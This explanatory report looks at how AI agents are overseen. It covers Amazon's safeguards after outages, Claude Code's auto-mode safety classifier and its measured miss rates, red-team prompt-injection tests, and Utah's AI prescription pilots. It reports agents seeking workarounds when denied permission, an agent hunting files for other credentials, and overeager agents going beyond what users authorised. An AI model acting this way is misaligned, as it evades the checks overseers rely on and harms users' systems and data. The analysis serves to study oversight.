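After December, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, along with other safeguards that it did not name. Peer review fits Amazon's diagnosis of misconfigured access. It would also bring back the second person whom the Financial Times's sources complained was missing, so it is a sensible remedy on either account.

If Amazon had blamed Kiro's judgement, it would have had reason to change the agent as well. By June, Brandwine was describing measures of that kind: fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum level of privilege for each agent, and narrower permissions generated for each task. Brandwine said that when an agent is told only that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to do the same thing. Explaining that the action would harm production had worked "dramatically better", according to Brandwine, who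 gave no figures. A ban still has to cover the other ways an agent could do the same thing.

Amazon says it responded to the bad wiki advice by fixing the issue and updating its internal guidance. The Financial Times reported a much broader response, in which junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that it has no such requirement, and in its public reply it called reports of new approval rules false. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* both present the rule as fact. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, or that only some teams adopted, but both explanations are guesses.

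The evidence is better for a temporary slowdown on critical systems. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* quotes, via Business Insider, a document in which Treadwell wrote of "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. The policy covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* adds that these include ordering and payments and that the extra steps were to apply while Amazon strengthened its longer-term safeguards.

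The two March remedies would catch different failures. The reported sign-off rule depends on who made a change and whether they used AI. It would cover a junior engineer's AI-assisted spelling correction on a minor page, but not a senior engineer's handwritten change to checkout. It would not have applied to the six-hour outage if, as Amazon says, AI wrote none of the code involved. It would have caught the wiki mistake only if "AI-assisted" includes changes made by hand after asking an AI tool for advice. Friction on Tier-1 systems depends on what a change could break, so it would apply regardless of who made the change or whether they used AI.

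*AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) gives another reason not to build rules around AI alone. In October 2025, AWS had a far larger outage when two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the internet address of one of its main database services. The published cause was a defect in ordinary automation, so no rule about AI-written code would have helped. Hall argues that blaming every outage on a language model hides how the outages happened. Blaming "user error" can hide this too, because it doesn't explain why one user's mistake could do so much damage.

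Both accounts have weaknesses. Amazon has an interest in clearing Kiro of blame because it sells the tool to its cloud customers, and the Financial Times relied on unnamed sources. A log showing Kiro's proposed plan, the role it used and any approval it received would settle most of the dispute about the December outage.

### What sign-off costs

Agents can produce changes faster than people can review them. Suppose a senior engineer reviews the work of six junior colleagues who each make two changes a day. At 20 minutes per change, reviewing takes four hours a day. If agents double the number of changes, it takes eight hours, a full working day. To get back to four hours, the engineer must review each change in ten minutes, even those that need the full 20. These numbers are invented, but any fixed team of reviewers must either delay changes or skim them once there are more than it has time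 to review properly.

Amazon was poorly placed to take on the extra work. It wanted 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week, according to TechRadar. It had also cut more than 30,000 jobs since October 2025. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* quotes a longstanding employee as saying that the workload "just feels untenable". Engineers had told the Financial Times that they were handling more urgent incidents because of the cuts, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more disruption. In 2025, TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* had already reported that some teams had halved in size but still had to deliver as much code, and that many engineers were spending more of their time reviewing what AI had written.

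When reviewers are tired, sign-off may also do more to assign blame than to improve safety. AWS warns that when every action needs approval, consent becomes "reflexive" and liability shifts to people "placed in a position to fail". Brandwine says reviewers do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. Both are talking about approving agents' actions, a problem Anthropic has since measured in Claude Code. But a long queue of code changes could tire reviewers in much the same way.

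Senior review is still useful because an experienced engineer might know that a wiki page is years out of date when neither the junior engineer nor the AI tool has that information. Such knowledge is scarce, so it makes sense to use it on checkout and payments first. AWS recommends much the same approach, reserving human decisions for high-consequence operations and giving agents more freedom in one type of work at a time, as records show that people agree with the agents' recommendations.

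### Whether the rules lasted or worked

The 90-day reset began in March and should have ended around June. Amazon does not appear to have published how it ended or how many outages the Tier-1 systems had before and after the reset.

A fall in outages would be only weak evidence that the reset worked. Amazon introduced it after an exceptionally bad week, so an ordinary week would have looked like an improvement anyway. Slowing releases also reduces outages simply by reducing the number of changes. A fairer test would compare outages per thousand changes on the 335 systems with the rate on other systems over the same months. Amazon probably has the data, since it reviews its incidents internally, but outsiders cannot run the comparison.

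In June, Brandwine said that keeping a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard", which suggests that at least part of the company was moving away from routine approvals. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers to stress results for customers over how much AI the engineers use. The memo behind the change came from the retail division, where the March outages had happened. *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026) notes that the memo calls adoption rates a deeply flawed measure and invites engineers to document where AI tools don't help.

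The same memo recommends watching the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that are not embracing the tools. An engineer who decides a tool is unsuitable for a critical system and stops using it there could be flagged by this measure. Neely worries that engineers will then share bad news about the tools only in private. If they do, managers may not hear about a risky tool until it causes an outage.

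## Claude Code's move from human approval to an automatic check

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user's permission before almost every command it ran or file it changed. In August 2026 Anthropic began starting new sessions on its individual and team plans in "auto mode", in which a second AI model decides whether to allow an action. Anthropic had concluded that people mostly weren't reading the requests, and that the model would stop more dangerous commands than they did. Good evidence supports the first claim, but whether the second is true depends on who the people are, what they have at stake and how many requests they have already seen.

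### How often people say yes

Approval fatigue is the decline in people's attention when they have to approve many routine actions. Brandwine had described it at Amazon without giving figures. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Yet users rejected 39% of plans, the longer proposals that Claude Code can present before it starts work.

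A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99 of every 100 were harmless. The contrast with plans is more suggestive of carelessness, because it shows that the same users will object when they read something. But people often reject a plan because they would have designed the program differently, so the 39% figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

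Many users found ways to avoid the permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI's own staff, a sizable minority of whom had pre-approved every command beginning with "python". Without an automatic check, then, many users would realistically have had no check at all.

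Developers who carefully review their agents' code seem almost as likely as developers in general to approve actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Code review would not make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

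Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many requests they approve. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than other developers for six of the seven types of action. However, developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to the code tended to review the most sensitive actions more closely. All these findings are self-reported and come from a sample that the researchers did not intend to be representative.

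### How the check works

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview. The launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the mode might let some risky actions through and recommended using it in isolated environments.

The harness lets some actions go ahead without a check by the second model. These include actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, and specific commands that the user has approved in advance. The harness suspends the very broad approval rules that many users had written. The agent can also edit files inside its project, since programmers normally keep old versions of those and can review the changes later.

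Most other actions, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to the second model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the model to make a bad decision, and without the results, the model isn't exposed to hostile instructions in a web page or file. The model also loses some context. If the agent asks to cancel a job by its number, for example, the model can't check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

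The model first gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to block the action when in doubt. If the verdict is to allow the action, the harness runs it. If the verdict is to block, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. The check takes little computation because most actions go through only the quick first stage.

At both stages, the model has to assess whether the user authorised the action as well as whether it is dangerous. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name. The check should block this because the job might belong to someone else. It should also block an agent that hits a login error and starts searching files for other credentials, as PocketOS's agent did in Cursor.

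When the check refuses an action, the harness returns the refusal to the agent and instructs it to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. The agent often finds one, so after a mistaken refusal it usually needs only one more attempt. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops and prompts the user.

That handover requires someone to be present. In March, the harness ended an unattended run when it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current product documentation, *Permission modes*, the blocked action still does not run, but the agent now continues working. This is more convenient for overnight jobs, but a run that keeps hitting refusals no longer has to stop at that point.

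### What 52 cases can show

The automatic check's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Anthropic measured the false-positive rate on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, and the false-negative rate on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which the agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted.

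| | False positives (10,000 actions) | False negatives (52 actions) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 0.4% is fairly precise because it represents about 40 actions. If chance is the only source of error, the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 0.5%. The 17% is less precise because it represents only about nine actions out of 52. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.173 × 0.827 / 52), or 5.2 percentage points. A margin of 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% range of 7% to 28%. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, gives 9% to 30%. The check might therefore miss as few as one overeager action in 11 or as many as nearly one in three.

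Even that range assumes that the 52 cases are typical. Anthropic found them in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so any that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to choose what information the model should receive, which probably makes the results look better than they would on new cases. The check missed 5.7% of another 1,000 attempts to send private data to outsiders, but those were artificial.

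In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a piece of work has not necessarily agreed to an irreversible deletion. Anthropic says it tried rewording the model's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher miss rate, 81%, on deliberately ambiguous tasks, and attributes the difference to the workload.

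### Missed harm against interrupted work

Suppose a company's agents submit 10,000 actions a week to the check, and 20 of them are dangerous. Both numbers are invented. Applying Anthropic's rates gives the following results:

| | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | 0 |
| First stage alone | 1.3 | 848 |
| Both stages | 3.4 | 40 |

Adding the second stage prevents about 808 mistaken refusals a week at the company but lets through about two more dangerous actions, or roughly one for every 390 refusals avoided. If a mistaken refusal wastes one minute, the second stage is worth having if the average dangerous action does less than six and a half hours' worth of damage. Most overeager actions in ordinary programming probably do less than that, but losing a production database does far more.

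The answer also depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If there were two a week instead of 20, the second stage would be worth having as long as each one caused no more than about 65 hours of damage. Because the 17% is uncertain, the 3.4 in the table could be anywhere from 1.9 to 5.9.

No single setting suits both a scratch file and a payment system, so it makes sense to be stricter about some actions than others. Anthropic has done this with auto mode's check, which is now supposed to refuse to send code or secrets to outsiders, whatever the user has said. To send them anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

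Another way to reduce both kinds of error is to require decisions on fewer actions. OpenAI's Codex, a rival programming agent, works by default in a sandbox, an enforced boundary within which it can edit certain files but can't reach the network. Only requests to go beyond the sandbox need approval, and since April 2026 users have been able to let a second AI agent decide those requests. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the second agent refused seven of the other 720. In a separate test, it caught 90.3% of overeager actions, but the figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's because OpenAI's cases were artificial.

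A company could instead send every doubtful action to a person, but that only helps while the person is paying attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches everything up to some number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer who can handle 25 requests reaches that minimum at the 65th. Turan applied this to 125 sample actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Sending all of them to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only the riskiest 64% let through 42%. Turan chose the fatigue curve without fitting it to data on real reviewers, so the simulation shows that more review can be less safe if people tire this way, but not that they do.

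### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested people before it changed the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do programming work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

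The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed only 6 that the testers stopped. The remaining 110 commands got past both. Having the testers review whatever auto mode allowed would therefore have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, a small gain for a large number of interruptions.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest. Fatigue within a session also can't be the main reason for the poor result, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early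 on.

They may have missed so many because they had little at stake. The code wasn't theirs, they were working in a test environment, and the vendor was paying them to do a programming task. An engineer about to change the company's own database has much more reason to read the request, as does a senior engineer who signs off a colleague's change at Amazon or a physician who reviews an AI's prescriptions in Utah. The study is good evidence about how people approve requests in work they don't own. Owners probably catch more, but how many more is unknown.

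An experiment with a very different result suggests that ownership isn't the whole explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, even though they too had nothing at stake.

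Yan's participants read a plain description of each action, while the testers saw a command. Yan's participants also made only 18 decisions, and they should have refused more than a third of the actions, which gave them a reason to keep reading. A programmer may approve hundreds of harmless requests before seeing a bad one. The two studies also measured different things, since an unwanted lounge pass is much less serious than a dangerous command. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 59.6% is large enough to suggest that how well people review actions depends heavily on what they are shown and how often.

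Asking Yan's participants for approval less often did not help them block more unrequested actions, at least over such a short session. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions itself and left ten for the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the group asked to decide on every action.

### Harm in real sessions

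The testers faced artificial commands, so Anthropic also looked at real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Severity ran from 0, for something fully reversible on the user's own machine, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7.

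Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval involved harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under auto mode. The rate was lower under auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested. Unlike the tester study, this one covers people working on their own projects, with their own data at risk.

The weakness is that users chose their own mode. Anthropic had been telling them since March that auto mode was no substitute for careful review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice used manual approval for the sessions in which production-level harm was possible, which would make manual approval look worse even if both modes were equally safe. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes one such engineer, Chad Kunsman of the business software company Gusto, who uses auto mode for most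 jobs but checks each tool call by hand when working on production infrastructure.

Anthropic's comparison also can't show which mode does less harm overall, because it covers only flagged sessions and Anthropic doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. If, hypothetically, the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because the latter run longer and do more, then 10,000 sessions of each kind would include 100 and 300 flagged sessions. At Anthropic's rates, about 6 of the manual sessions and 7 of the auto mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm, making auto mode slightly worse.

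A trial would fix both problems if it randomly assigned willing users to one mode or the other and counted serious harm across all their sessions. Anthropic could have run one while auto mode was still optional.

Refusals are also weak evidence. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included at least one, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the check is effective. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.996^26). Someone would have to review the refused actions to know whether they were harmful.

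### Objections and replies

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, accepts that constant approval requests wear people out and that auto mode is better than asking them to keep clicking. But Willison (2026) points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, which would be about two a week in the invented company above. He would rather keep agents away from any data or tools they could use to do harm.

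Anthropic bases its case on a comparison with what people were actually doing, and by that measure 11% is a large improvement. This does not answer Willison's point about access, but an automatic check is compatible with limiting access. Gusto gives its agents narrow permissions before the check is involved, and engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, ban the most dangerous commands in their settings.

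Agents also do more in auto mode. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. A check that judges each action better than a person can still let through more harm in total if agents take many more actions. People also have fewer chances to notice that a job is going wrong.

Willison also wants more independent confirmation, particularly on prompt injection, where someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. Anthropic had commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test this with 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. None succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. However, only 0.09% had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the test could show very little about what the check added. Another outside company, Apollo Research, spent two weeks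 looking for weaknesses. After Anthropic made changes in response, the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic's own advice raises perhaps the most awkward objection. In the August announcement, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and it warns in the documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". If people stop only 13.6% of dangerous commands, it isn't obvious why they should be trusted with the most dangerous ones. The best reply is that the advice is for a different kind of review. Kunsman checks a few important actions, knows the system and expects to answer for the result. Nobody has measured how well people do under those conditions, but there are good reasons to expect them to do better than a paid tester reviewing a fiftieth request.

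In auto mode, users can still write "ask" rules, which require a person's approval for particular commands, and "deny" rules, which forbid them. The harness applies both before it consults the model. Users can also tell the agent not to release anything until they have looked at it, and the check will treat that as a reason to block a release. But that instruction can disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

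People don't necessarily write firm rules when they have the chance. Yan asked a third group to set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, deferring most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up for approval. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, the lowest share of the three groups.

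Better evidence for each decision may help both people and models. A command's effects depend on the files it uses as well as its wording. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a check that runs each command in an isolated container and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, the software restores the earlier state. On one set of 682 test tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with this check and in at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems. The method suits damage to local files, but it can't undo an email or a payment. The container therefore has no network access, and a person or an automatic check must still decide beforehand whether an agent may send one.

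By late November, auto mode had become the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, except at organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Sessions at those organisations still start in a mode that asks a person for approval.

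## Prescriptions issued by AI in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The system, made by Doctronic, covers about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. In October the state let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to write new prescriptions for acne. In both pilots, physicians check every prescription at first and fewer as the AI builds up a record. This approach, called staged autonomy, gives a system more freedom in steps, each conditional on its record in the step before. It avoids asking people to approve everything forever, which worked badly in Claude Code. But each step has to be long enough to reveal the mistakes that matter, and Utah's early steps are too short to reveal rare ones.

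### A promise not to enforce the rules

Utah law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. To test software that prescribes, the state uses a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator relaxes particular rules for one company, for a limited time and under supervision. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the sandbox, and the agency that regulates the company's industry must also sign each agreement.

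The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. Despite the title, Doctronic and the two state bodies signed it in October 2025. The licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals, as long as Doctronic follows the contract. The promise lasts 12 months, and either the office or Doctronic can end it at any time, for any reason. It doesn't affect federal law, privacy law or a patient's right to sue.

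The contract also protects the physician whose name goes on the prescription. If that physician relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient, the division will not enforce its unprofessional conduct rules over the renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for these professionals as "untouched". The standards themselves may be unchanged, but the division has agreed not to enforce some of them when the physician knows least about the patient.

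### From pill bottle to pharmacy

To renew a prescription, a patient creates a free account, proves their identity with a selfie and photo ID, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software reads the drug and dose, checks that the name matches, and queries Surescripts, a service that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

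Otherwise the AI asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the AI approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days, and the pharmacist sees that an AI produced the prescription. If the case is complex or the answers conflict, it goes to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal back to one. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fortune (2026) that the process almost always takes less than 30 minutes.

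The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The contract lists 192 permitted drugs, but the state has since removed flecainide, for irregular heartbeat, and a headache medicine containing butalbital. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after launch, reports that an outside security test found possible ways to fool the system. The office says that hard stops still prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances.

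### 250 patients or 250 prescriptions

Under the contract, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, prescriptions go straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Other accounts, such as JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, describe the first step as 250 renewals in each drug class, probably because the rule changed. According to the office's FAQ, the pilot was originally going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and the office's approval.

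The new rule is much stricter. If the groups are the nine classes in the contract's drug list, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every class has reached the next stage. Under the old rule, 250 patients taking blood pressure pills could have been enough to move blood thinners to the next stage too. Counting prescriptions instead of patients weakens the rule slightly, because one patient can have several prescriptions. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription.

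The contract names physician agreement as a benchmark for moving to the next stage but, unlike later contracts, sets no minimum rate. Under one of those later contracts, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

### What 91% and 97% agreement mean

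In May the state published a data sheet on Doctronic's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, a second reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that the figure is 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approved it.

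Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, physician thought it right to | 193 |
| AI escalated, physician thought it overcautious | 87 |

The 91% is a better measure than the 97%, which includes a second physician's review of only the renewals that the first had hesitated to approve. That review could raise the AI's score but couldn't catch mistakes among the renewals that the first physician had approved. Doctronic would fail Legion's 98% requirement with either figure, but would pass Nolla's 95% requirement with the 97%.

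Neither article gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 100 cases, and so 72 recommended renewals, the true rate could be from about 82% to 96%, rather than exactly 91%, allowing for chance alone. With 1,000 cases, the range would be 89% to 93%.

At launch, a state spokesperson told Axios that the AI matched human doctors in more than 99% of cases (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). That figure probably comes from a company study, cited in the contract, of 500 urgent-care visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of those visits, but its first-choice diagnosis matched in only 81%. The study did not test prescription renewals.

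Agreement with physicians is a sensible early measure because it can be measured immediately, while harm from a drug may take months to appear. But the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a stomach ulcer, the physician might not know about the ulcer either. Agreement can also be high because most renewals are harmless. If 95 of every 100 are appropriate, an AI that approved everything would agree with a perfect physician 95% of the time and catch none of the dangerous ones.

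The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, says that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, but two physicians can overlook the same problem. The severity of the disagreements is more informative. In the early months, Doctronic rated the disagreements from no risk to "minor-to-moderate", and by three months neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office.

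### Nolla's new prescriptions for acne

Nolla's AI makes the first treatment decision, whereas Doctronic's only continues an earlier one, so the state restricts Nolla's to mild and moderate acne in adults. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app scores severity from facial photographs taken at five angles and chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug. Hard stops block patients or escalate their cases if they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

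In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, physicians review all prescriptions weekly, after they have gone to the pharmacy. In the third, they review a monthly sample of at least 10%. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) puts the boundaries between stages at the 100th and 500th patients. It describes the third-stage sample as weekly, but the office's FAQ lists weekly reviews for the second stage and monthly ones for the third.

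For the pilot to advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the reviewing physicians, no missed hard stops and the office's approval. The ban on missed hard stops is the most useful of these conditions because, without it, many easy cases could make up for one prescription to a pregnant patient. A severe adverse event, which Nolla must report within 24 hours, pauses the AI's independent prescribing and brings back physician review of every case.

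### Which harms the stages can detect

By the rule of three, explained earlier, if no serious harm occurs in n cases, the true rate is probably below 3/n. The table applies this rule to 100 and 500 cases, the boundaries Bruce gives for Nolla, and to Doctronic's 250. The last two columns give the chance of at least one serious harm in that many cases if the true rate were 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

| Cases without serious harm | Highest plausible rate | Chance of at least one, if 1 in 100 | Chance of at least one, if 1 in 1,000 |
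|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 | 63% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 | 92% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 | 99% | 39% |

The stages can therefore reveal an AI that makes serious mistakes fairly often, but they will probably miss a harm that affects one patient in 1,000. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but it is more worrying for blood thinners, especially because Doctronic's founders expected tens of thousands of patients in the first year. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, 20,000 renewals would lead to about 20 serious harms.

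Counting different drugs together makes the record even weaker. Suppose 30 of the first 250 renewals were for blood thinners. Even if all 30 went well, the rate of serious harm from blood thinners could be as high as 10%. If all 250 had been for blood thinners and gone well, that limit would fall to 1.2%, which is the best argument for the state's new rule.

Doctronic may also never learn of some harms. A patient may bleed weeks after a renewal and go to a hospital that doesn't know an AI renewed the prescription. The contract requires Doctronic to report only the adverse outcomes it learns of.

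In the last stage, sampling will also miss most isolated errors. With a 10% random sample, a bad prescription has a 90% chance of not being reviewed. The AI would have to issue 29 bad prescriptions for reviewers to have a 95% chance of sampling even one. At the 5% minimum in Doctronic's contract, it would have to issue 59. Sampling can show that the overall error rate is rising, but it is a poor way to find a rare and dangerous mistake. Reviewing every blood thinner renewal and fewer vitamin D renewals would make better use of the same physicians' time.

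Doctronic may also change the software. Its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously. That might help patients, but the less cautious system would differ from the one the physicians checked. The contract provides for regular updates but does not state that a major update returns the pilot to phase one.

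Michelle Mello of Stanford, who is also on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, raised a similar concern in a commentary that TechTarget describes. She warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an already accepted tool and faces less scrutiny than it did at first. Utah requires written approval to add a drug or a new kind of prescription, which gives some protection against authority creep, the gradual widening of what an agent may do without anyone deciding that it should. Changes to how readily the AI approves a renewal are harder to see.

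### The licensing board's call for a halt

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They complained that they learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every renewal, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

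The board's chair, Alan Smith, later gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a condition that causes internal bleeding. Smith said patients' conditions have often changed when they return after six months.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. This was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it did not answer the board's concern about later phases, when a patient could receive the drug before any physician had looked at the case.

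Two weeks later, the state accepted several of the clinical objections. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide and asking about bleeding before each renewal of three blood-thinning drugs, with a physician visit after about 90 days. In it, the office also told Doctronic to delete a clause denying liability for malpractice and to stop applying a damages cap (the greater of $200 or six months' fees) to renewals in the pilot.

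The memo's recommendation on medical records was less strict. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug but not that their kidneys have since deteriorated. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full record or arrange a free telehealth appointment, but instead recommended that Doctronic offer both and record the reason if the patient declines. One of its arguments was that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The exclusion is looser than this argument requires, because in the same memo the office asked for laboratory results before renewals of blood thinners and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and mentioned that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list.

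Some patients may also have fewer check-ups. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a medical journal commentary, notes that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and look for other problems. Doctronic's contract limits the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician, so these check-ups should not disappear. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

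### Access, cost and delay

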